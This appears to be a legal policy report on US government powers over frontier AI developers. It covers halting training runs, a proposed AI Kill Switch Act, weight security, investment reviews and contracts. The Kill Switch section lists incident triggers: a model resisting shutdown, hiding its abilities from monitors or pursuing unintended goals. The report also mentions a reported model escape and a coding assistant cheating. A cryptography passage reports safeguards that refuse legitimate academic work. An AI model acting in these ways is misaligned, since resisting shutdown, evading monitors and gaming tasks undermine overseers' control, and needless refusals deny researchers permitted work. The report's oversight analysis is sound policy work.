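The government would have trouble proving that the Texas developer acted "knowingly". The developer knows that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but it doesn't know of anyone who is using it to do that. It would rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), although that case concerned a different statute. The Supreme Court held there that social media companies hadn't knowingly helped an Islamic State attack just by knowing that the group used their platforms. The Court also read the chemical weapons law narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), refusing to apply it to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox.

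Officials could strengthen their case by telling the developer what they know. If they showed the developer that a particular terrorist group was using its model to make a toxin, and the developer kept serving that group, it could hardly claim ignorance. This would support an order to cut off the group and perhaps to limit the model's public release. It wouldn't support an order to stop training, because the run isn't yet helping anybody. The exception would be a developer that was training the model in order to make a weapon. The government could both sue and prosecute that developer.

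### Pathogen rules and copyright

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who can have certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The law behind it requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in broad terms, to set up security measures that prevent terrorists from getting them. HHS could in theory read this provision to cover AI models that help people make these agents. LawAI thinks HHS sees its authority much more narrowly, and that courts would probably strike down a licensing system based on this provision alone. The provision does not give HHS authority to stop a training run.

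A judge could stop a run under copyright law by barring a developer from training on works it had no permission to use. But the copyright owners would have to bring the case, so federal officials couldn't count on it in an emergency. The biggest settlement so far, Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books, did not restrict training. A judge had already ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use.

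### Grades and speed

The grades below assume that the Texas developer trains the model, lets its own staff use it, and then starts selling access to Americans.

| Power | Stop training | Stop internal use | Stop public access | How soon an order could come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA allocation | Contested, probably loses | Contested, probably loses | Contested, probably loses | Days |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Contested, very weak | Contested, very weak | Contested, very weak | Hours |
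| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | None without a grid emergency | None without a grid emergency | None without a grid emergency | About a day |
| FTC Act, section 5 | None, unless the data was illegal | None, unless the data was illegal | Contested | Days to weeks |
| Atomic Energy Act | None | None | Contested, for nuclear weapons data only | About a day |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | None without a weapons purpose | None without a weapons purpose | Contested | Days |

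The two powers that could apply to training let the government control equipment, so they don't depend on what the developer knows or whether it has customers. They are legally weak because the government would be using them for a purpose Congress never mentioned, and the major questions doctrine would weaken them further.

### Agreeing to a joint pause

If several developers were willing to pause, antitrust law might discourage them, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can face lawsuits and criminal charges. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust liability when they carry out a voluntary defense agreement that the President has approved.

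LawAI lists several agreements that developers might make this way. They could agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs, or agree to all stop certain research when one of them finds a dangerous capability. They could also monitor one another and account for their use of computing power, which would make cheating harder.

Setting up an agreement takes time because the Attorney General has to find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose, and the government has to consult the public. In May 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement to produce and distribute medical supplies during the pandemic, which took effect that August. On a similar schedule, the Texas training run would have finished before an agreement took effect, so an AI agreement would be useful in an emergency only if the companies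 had arranged it beforehand.

Section 708 clearly lets the government approve a joint pause that serves the national defense, but it doesn't let the government order one or force anyone to join. The Texas developer could refuse and keep training, perhaps more eagerly if its competitors had stopped.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. It would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

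The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. That could be any of the following:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
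- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The order has to be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day, a far more serious threat than the fines in the older statutes.

As written, the bill wouldn't apply to the Texas developer. It covers only companies that offer a model to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would have to update the definition of a covered company every year, so it might be able to widen the definition. Even if the developer were covered, most of the actions the bill lists, such as stopping inference and ending users' access, are for models in use. An order to "shut down" a model might include stopping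 its training, but the bill doesn't mention training.

The bill's trigger also fits recent events less well than its sponsors suggest. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the escape of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to the export order against Anthropic. The bill would probably cover the escape, though OpenAI could argue it happened during structured testing. It probably wouldn't cover the Anthropic case, because a flaw in a model's safeguards isn't a covered incident if nothing has yet gone wrong.

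Supporters argue that no current law guarantees developers can shut down their own models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to settle this before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes on a car and expects reliable controls to help American companies win customers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

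*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that lawmakers proposing kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the official who decides, but it is less clear about what could be shut off and when. A coding assistant that cheats on a task could be pursuing an unintended goal, so the secretary could treat fairly minor misbehavior as a covered incident. The requirement of a proportionate response would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

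Deciding what to shut off is partly a technical problem. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that officials can intervene at many levels, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a whole data center, and that the developer often doesn't control the relevant switch. An order to a developer wouldn't stop copies of its model running on someone else's servers. Officials could reach some of those copies because the bill also covers systems that incorporate another company's model, but only at companies large enough to qualify.

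The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as the danger. A sudden shutdown could do harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill partly addresses this by directing Homeland Security, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

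Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill this year (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

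## Can the government require developers to protect their model weights?

The government can punish someone who steals a developer's model weights, and it can ask the developer how it guards them. No general statute lets an agency set security standards for private companies, but Congress has passed statutes that do this for other industries. Companies that run the electricity grid must meet federal cybersecurity standards. Within weeks of the 2021 cyberattack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline owners to tighten their security.

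### Punishing the thief and questioning the owner

Two federal laws cover most ways of stealing weights. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, while ordinary commercial theft carries up to 10 years.

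An insider may violate only one of these laws. Suppose a researcher who is allowed to open the weights copies them and takes them to a competitor. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the computer fraud law doesn't cover people who misuse files they are allowed to open. The trade secret law would still apply. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding under that law. Ding, a former Google engineer, had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

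Weights count as a trade secret only if their owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep them secret. A developer that left its weights on an open server could lose trade secret protection, so it has a legal reason to take some care. But measures that are reasonable for a business may be much too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Prosecutors also act after the theft. They often can't arrest a hacker who works for a foreign government, and a conviction doesn't get the stolen weights back.

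Before a theft, officials can use section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask a developer about its security, as they did under President Biden's order, but they can't use it to require improvements.

### Security rules for defense contractors

A developer that works for the Pentagon accepts security rules as a condition of the work. To handle classified information, it needs a facility clearance, which it can get only if a federal agency or an existing contractor sponsors it. It must then vet its staff, use approved storage, watch for insider threats and limit foreign influence over the company.

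The rules for classified information protect only the government's secrets, so a cleared developer could keep military plans in a guarded room and its own commercial weights on an ordinary server. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information must meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but a commercial model's weights usually aren't information that the Pentagon has asked them to protect.

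Congress started to change this in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for the AI it buys (quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, 2025). The covered technology includes model weights. According to Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the Pentagon must write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification program for contractors' cybersecurity. The framework would then bind companies that develop, store or host AI for the department.

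Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA is the closest thing in federal law to a security standard for weights, but it binds a developer only once the Pentagon puts the section's security framework into that developer's contract. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* classifies the section as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector, and notes that the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it sets the requirements. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own AI security policy, which was due within 180 days (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*).

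If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, the framework would also have to cover every copy of the weights, including those used only for commercial customers. Strict rules for the servers that handle military work would achieve little if a thief could steal the same weights from a less secure server. But the developer might prefer to give up the contract if the Pentagon demanded protection for every copy.

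Contractors that accept cybersecurity terms have reason to meet them. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misleads the government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. Freshfields, a law firm, describes a steady series of settlements under the act in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to meet them.

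A House Armed Services subcommittee draft for fiscal 2027 includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would help the department learn about break-ins, but it wouldn't set a security standard for developers outside the defense business.

### What export controls and consumer law add

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put weights back under export controls, developers would have to keep them from any foreign national who lacked a required license, including their own staff. In practice they would need to check nationalities, restrict access and keep records. The regulations also encourage encryption, because a company can generally send or store a controlled file abroad without a license if it encrypts the file end to end to a set standard and keeps it out of Russia, China and some other countries.

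BIS can also require better security as a condition of a license. The 2025 rule that listed advanced weights would have made some permissions to keep them abroad depend on meeting security standards, but BIS never enforced the rule.

But a company violates export controls by exporting something, not by having poor security. A developer with only American staff could leave its weights on an unsecured laptop in the United States without breaking these rules. If a foreign spy then copied the file, the spy would be the exporter. BIS might argue that a company that had ignored repeated warnings was partly responsible, but it would be hard to turn that argument into a duty to meet a particular security standard.

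The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more experience acting against poor security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let it sue a hotel company after hackers stole guests' payment card details. The FTC was protecting the guests in that case, but when someone steals a developer's weights, the developer suffers the immediate loss.

The FTC could argue that models sometimes memorize personal data from their training, so a stolen copy might reveal it. That would support an order to protect or remove the personal data, but the weights could still be worth stealing after the data was removed. The FTC could also argue that criminals would use the stolen model against consumers. That injury is less direct than a stolen card number, and a court might not accept the argument.

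An FTC order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to overhaul its security without clearly specifying how.

The FTC would have a better case against a developer that broke a promise about security. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The FTC could call it deceptive if a developer described strong protections that it didn't have and the claim was likely to influence customers. A developer could avoid that risk by promising less protection.

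### Why the government can't classify a private model

Officials cannot classify a dangerous model as Top Secret if a company built it with its own money, data and staff. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, allows it only for information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for the government. "Control" means that an agency already has the authority to regulate access to the information.

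A President could rewrite the order, because the limit isn't in a statute, but that still wouldn't give the government much power over the company. The classification system works largely because the people who handle secrets have agreed to its rules in return for a job, a contract or a clearance. A developer that had made no such agreement would have a strong argument that classifying its weights didn't oblige it to improve its security.

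Private work can become classified when the company involves the government in it. If a developer trained a version of its model for the Pentagon on secret intelligence reports, the government could classify the resulting weights, and the developer would have to keep them in a cleared facility. The public version would remain unclassified.

The Atomic Energy Act's category for nuclear weapons information, Restricted Data, can cover information the government doesn't own, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". If a model could reliably explain how to build a nuclear bomb, the Energy Department could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data, much as a compressed folder contains documents. The developer would reply that the weights are only numbers and that the design doesn't exist until the model writes it.

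Even if the Energy Department won that argument, it would have trouble using the classification to impose a security standard. The Act lets the department make rules to protect Restricted Data that someone receives in connection with an activity the Act authorizes, such as work under a government permit. A developer whose model produced a design from public physics papers received nothing from the government and has no permit. The government can also seek injunctions under the Act, but that power is aimed at violations such as disclosure rather than at poor security practices such as weak passwords.

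The theory also covers only nuclear information. A developer could try to remove that information from its model, but the weights would be just as attractive to a thief who wanted to use the model to hack banks.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government keep private work secret. The Patent Office shows patent applications that might affect national security to the Defense Department and other agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last up to a year, but the office can renew them. Roughly 6,000 have been in force at a time in recent years. Inventors under an order can seek compensation for losses it causes, but those who willfully disclose the invention face up to two years in prison.

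In 1978, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Patent Office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within two months.

The Invention Secrecy Act doesn't fit model weights well, because a secrecy order applies to an invention described in a patent application. Developers keep their weights secret, so they have no reason to file an application for them. A developer might try to patent a training method, but the application wouldn't include trillions of weights. The government could use a secrecy order to stop a company from publishing a new training technique that it had tried to patent, but a company worried about this could keep the technique as a trade secret instead.

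### The NSA's request on cryptography

In late 2026 the NSA apparently got the leading developers to restrict sensitive research without a public legal order. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

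By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, one source said, and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

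Nobody has publicly cited a legal authority for the request. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement mentions no order, statute or pause. The NSA said on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) calls the request a directive but says it is unclear what authority the agency has to impose restrictions. A secret order or a contract term is possible, but the public evidence points to a request.

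The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems. Neither role gives it power over a private company's research. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make". His view explains why OpenAI cooperated, but the government's decision doesn't give it legal authority.

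Reuters reports that the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, having the agency see major code-breaking results first, and limiting what commercial users can do, among other proposals. Reuters could not determine whether the government intends these as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

If a company refused, the government's best option would probably be export controls. BIS already controls software designed to break codes and the technology needed to develop it, and a new mathematical attack might count as that technology. Researchers can usually share basic research with foreign colleagues without a license if they intend to publish it, but Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will not publish their methods, so they may have lost that exemption. Commerce could then require a license before a foreign employee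 saw the findings, but it couldn't use export controls to stop an all-American team.

A section of the Espionage Act makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes that the US government uses. The companies gave the government their findings, so officials could classify the government's copy and argue that the companies must now keep the findings secret too. That would be a bold argument, since the companies made the discovery themselves, and it would restrict disclosure but not further research.

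The NSA could get its clearance rule most easily by hiring the companies, because work done under a government contract can be classified, and clearance rules would then apply. The companies would have to agree, and some of their best cryptographers might be unable to take part. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American researchers could be forbidden from seeing their own work.

The NSA has relied on cooperation before. After the Davida dispute, a panel convened at the agency's urging recommended in 1981 that cryptographers voluntarily show it their papers before publishing them. Some did, and others legally ignored the recommendation.

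Supporters of a pause can point to a fear among intelligence officials, described by VandeHei, that China might steal the research. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind American ones.

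A voluntary restriction can also affect people who never agreed to it. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that Anthropic has banned all customers from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects its new safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block legitimate work in number theory. Grubbs, a cryptographer, says colleagues already find that frontier models refuse ordinary academic requests. Researchers would struggle to challenge the ban in court because the First Amendment limits the government, not a company's terms of use. They would first have to show that officials had coerced Anthropic into imposing it.

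In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they had "tightened security around our most capable models". They didn't say whether officials had asked for this, but no agency clearly had the power to order it.

### How much security the government can require

| What the government wants to do | Grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Punish people who steal weights | Clear | It acts after the theft, and the thief may be abroad |
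| Ask how a developer protects its weights | Clear for a one-time survey | It can't order improvements |
| Set a standard through contracts or licenses | Indirect | The developer can turn them down |
| Give scarce chips only to developers with good security | Contested | A developer with enough chips isn't affected |
| Set a standard for every frontier developer | None | No statute provides for one |

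The chip idea has some support in official guidance. LawAI cites a federal committee's view that the DPA's priority and allocation powers can help protect the country against cyberattacks, but a court might not accept this use as "allocating".

The test-case developer can therefore choose its own level of security. It doesn't need a contract or license that could carry security terms, and because it has no foreign investor, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can't impose them either. Its owners have a strong commercial reason to protect a model that was very expensive to train. But if someone stole the model, the owners would lose only their investment, and a hospital attacked with it would have had no say in how well they protected it.

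## What can reviews of foreign and outbound investment control?

When an AI developer takes money from a foreign investor, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can demand security measures as a condition of letting the deal go ahead, and the President can block the deal or unwind it years later. A newer Treasury program restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Both programs regulate investments, so officials can use them against a dangerous model only if it is connected to a deal.

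### Which deals CFIUS can review

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose other members include the Defense, Commerce, Justice and Energy departments. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the committee can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets or dismissing its top managers, so a minority stake with strong veto rights can be enough.

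Before 2018, a foreign investor could avoid review by buying a stake too small to give it control. LawAI cites a Pentagon report warning that Chinese investors were doing this with American startups, including AI companies. Congress responded by extending reviews to some minority stakes in businesses that develop critical technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. LawAI's memorandum describes the new rules as covering any foreign stake in a critical technology business, but the Treasury's regulations are narrower. The investor must also get at least one of the following:

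- access to important technical information that isn't public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member;
- a say in decisions about the technology, beyond voting its shares.

A frontier developer doesn't automatically count as a critical technology business. President Biden told CFIUS in 2022 to pay attention to AI, but the statute's definition of critical technology depends largely on export controls, which no longer list model weights. A developer could still qualify if it makes another controlled technology, or if it holds health information or other sensitive data on more than a million people. Many chatbot companies probably hold such data.

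Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the American business makes critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor. They must also file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor is taking at least 25% of a business in one of the three sensitive categories. Skipping a mandatory filing can bring a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

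A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can take another 45. If CFIUS sends the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide. Parties can ask for a 30-day assessment instead of a full review, but CFIUS may respond by requiring a full filing. Many investors file even when they don't have to, because CFIUS can rarely reopen a deal it has cleared but can review an uncleared deal at any time.

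### Eleven presidential blocks

This power can reach a small, completed purchase by an American company if a foreign citizen controls the buyer. In April 2024 HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought a chip business from Emcore for $2.92 million. CFIUS reviewed the deal only afterwards, and on January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up the business, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). It is the most recent known block. The Treasury was worried about access to Emcore's know-how and about chips going to buyers outside the United States, as Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* reports.

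Presidents had issued at least 11 such orders by then, four of them about chips. The first President Bush blocked an aerospace deal in 1990. LawAI counted six more blocks since 2012, of which three involved chips or chipmaking equipment. That count leaves out four orders:

- a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine near a missile base (2024);
- Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel (January 2025), which Trump later allowed on conditions;
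- the Chinese company Suirui's ownership of Jupiter Systems, which makes video displays for control rooms (July 2025);
- HieFo's purchase from Emcore (January 2026).

None of the 11 concerned a frontier AI developer. Formal blocks are rare partly because companies usually abandon a deal once they learn that CFIUS will recommend against it.

To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might use its interest to threaten national security. The President must also find that no other law, apart from IEEPA, is adequate to deal with the threat. Courts can't review these findings, but they can review the procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond before losing its wind farm projects.

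### What conditions CFIUS can attach

CFIUS often lets a risky deal go ahead if the parties sign a mitigation agreement. The agreement may require a government-approved security officer or board director, limits on what the investor's staff can see, and regular audits by an outside firm. A company that violates the agreement can face heavy penalties. In 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile, whose largest owner is German, had paid $60 million after failing to prevent or promptly report unauthorized access to sensitive data.

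Section 721 lets CFIUS impose these terms only to reduce a national security risk that "arises as a result of" the deal. In assessing that risk, the committee considers whether the investor is likely to do harm, what weakness in the American business it could exploit, and how bad the result would be. A danger that would be just as great without the investor doesn't count. The connection is much stronger for some AI terms than for others:

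| Term for an AI developer | Risk from the deal it would address | Strength of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the investor's staff away from weights and training code | The investor copies the model for its government | Strong |
| Hire an approved security officer and audit who opens the weights | The developer fails to enforce those limits | Strong |
| Put a government-approved director on the board | The investor influences decisions about security | Strong if the investor has real influence, otherwise weak |
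| Test every model for dangerous skills before release | Usually none | Weak |
| Stop a training run | Usually none | Very weak |

The strong terms could still make the model harder for hackers and disloyal employees to steal, because a developer would need restricted accounts, access logs and perhaps separate servers to keep an investor's engineers away from its weights. Unlike the security rules for defense contractors, these terms could apply to a purely commercial model.

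The government might also get terms that have little to do with the investor. When Trump let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in June 2025, the companies gave the government a "golden share" with vetoes over matters such as closing plants and moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A foreign owner might plausibly close American plants, so the veto on closures addresses a risk from the deal. The headquarters' location has a much less obvious connection to national security. But Nippon Steel wanted the deal and accepted the terms, so no court had to decide whether CFIUS could have imposed them. An AI developer that urgently needed foreign money might similarly accept terms on safety testing.

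Administration policy may make long-running conditions less likely. In February 2025 Trump told CFIUS to prefer specific actions that companies can finish by a deadline over open-ended compliance duties. Moving model weights to a more secure server would fit that policy better than years of audits.

### Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic

The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX owns part of Anthropic and has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Its founding partners are Mubadala, a state investment company, and the AI company G42. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX already held a stake in Anthropic when it co-led a $30 billion funding round for the company. It then joined a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. On November 19, MGX's unrealized gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion.

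MGX probably doesn't control Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares. CFIUS could therefore review MGX's stake only if Anthropic is in one of the sensitive categories and MGX received a board role, technical information or a say in technical decisions. Varghese gives the size of the funding rounds but not the rights MGX received.

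The rule on government-owned investors wouldn't have required a filing, because a 25% stake at the $965 billion valuation would have cost about $241 billion, nearly five times the $49 billion that MGX raised for its first fund. A filing could still have been required if Anthropic made critical technology that it would need a license to send to MGX.

Varghese mentions no CFIUS review of the investment, but one could have happened without becoming public. Section 721 requires the government to keep filings confidential, though the companies can disclose a review themselves.

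If CFIUS did review the stake and worried that MGX might pass technology to G42 or to a third country, it could bar MGX from seeing Anthropic's model weights, code or data center plans, and require Anthropic to report its contacts with MGX. It would have a weak case for making Anthropic submit each model to government tests of its hacking ability, because that ability would be just as dangerous if a US investor owned MGX's shares.

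Anthropic could also refuse to take more of MGX's money. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. CFIUS would have little influence over a developer with that much cash, beyond forcing an existing investor to sell. A startup running out of money would find it much harder to turn down an investment.

### The rule on American investment in Chinese AI

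American investors can help a foreign AI company with advice, contacts and prestige as well as money. In August 2023 President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to issue Executive Order 14105, which restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The Treasury rule that implements the order took effect on January 2, 2025, and mainly covers share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and new operations in China.

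The Treasury's current rule bans Americans from investing in a Chinese company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mostly biological sequences. It also bans investment in AI meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. If a model falls outside these bans but was trained with more than 10²³ operations, or is meant for certain other uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots, Americans can invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing the deal.

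The outbound investment program received roughly 100 notifications about AI and chip investments in about 21 months, or about five a month, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how many investments the ban prevented.

Congress gave the outbound investment program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), on December 18, 2025, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The COINS Act adds a Title VIII to the DPA. It extends the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro's government lasted, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered.

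The new statute makes the program harder to abolish. A President could have ended the original version by revoking Biden's order, as happened to the order on AI reporting. The law now requires the Treasury to issue regulations, and the program no longer depends on an emergency declaration. The old rule stays in force until the new one replaces it. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* gives March 13, 2027 as the deadline for the new rule.

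### A ban without a compute threshold

The Treasury proposed the new rule on October 22, 2026, and took comments until December 7. The rule would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The Treasury uses this phrase in place of the statute's term, "artificial intelligence", and a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to count as one.

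| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI investments it bans | Models above 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ for biological data), and military, intelligence or mass surveillance systems | Any AI system |
| AI investments it requires Americans to report | Models above 10²³ operations, and some other uses | No separate AI category, because the ban covers them all |
| Companies in other countries | Covered if they have certain ownership or business ties to China | Also covered if Chinese persons can direct their management, or if their main activities are in China |

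Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains the change as a response to rapid advances in AI. No single compute threshold can separate advanced models from ordinary ones for long. For example, a cluster just large enough to trigger Biden's proposed reporting rule could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at its theoretical peak. A Chinese company might also build a strong model with less computation, and an American investor may have no reliable way to check the company's figures.

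The drawback of this approach is that it treats a leading AI laboratory the same as a small maker of warehouse robots. Rhodium says the definition includes anything that runs on a model, from AI agents to self-driving cars. The Treasury would also stop receiving notifications about smaller AI investments, since they would be illegal. Officials could then know less about which Chinese AI startups attract American interest.

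The wider definition of a covered company responds to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore. According to Rhodium, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American venture firm's investment in Manus after the move. The proposal would also make American executives at foreign companies personally report certain deals they knowingly direct.

The proposed rule has large exceptions. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Enforcement may also be limited. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but the Treasury had requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions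 Are Clarified* (2026).

### What investment reviews add to each function

The President has clear authority to block a covered foreign investment, and the Treasury has clear authority to ban covered investments in Chinese AI. These powers don't translate easily into authority over an American developer's models:

| Function | CFIUS | Outbound rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compel reporting | Clear for information about a deal; indirect for regular reports on security | Clear for covered investments, but not for models |
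| Compel testing | Indirect, and only if the tests address a risk from the investor | None |
| Restrict exports | Indirect, by limiting what the investor can see or receive | None for models, though a ban on investment also limits the know-how that comes with it |
| Halt training | None without a risk from the investor | None in the United States |
| Secure weights | Indirect | None |
| Take control | Indirect and partial, through approved directors or vetoes | None |

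The outbound investment rules would apply to an American developer that tried to open an AI lab in China or form a joint venture with a Chinese developer, but they don't limit which models it can train in the United States.

The outbound statute would survive a lapse of the DPA's temporary provisions, as would section 721, because the general expiry clause doesn't list Title VIII. Section 721 has no expiry date, but the outbound statute expires after seven years, according to *COINS Act* (2026), so it would end in December 2032 unless Congress renewed it.

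The test-case developer has no foreign owners and invests nothing abroad, so neither program applies to it directly. CFIUS might affect it through its landlord. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company that leases space to technology firms. If the developer kept its computers in a building that a foreign fund was buying, CFIUS could require the fund to keep its staff out of the server rooms. This would make the developer's weights safer, but CFIUS would have no power to tell the developer which models to train or whether to test them.

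## What can the government get through contracts, funding and blacklisting?

As a customer, the federal government can ask an AI developer for things it has no power to order, such as safety tests or tighter security, and buy from someone else if the developer refuses. It can attach similar conditions to some grants. In 2026 the Pentagon went further and blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether that was legal.

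### The Procurement Act

The President's general power over contract terms comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. The Act lets the President set policies for an "economical and efficient" government purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that a policy needs a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The court upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines, accepting that lower inflation would eventually make the government's own purchases cheaper.

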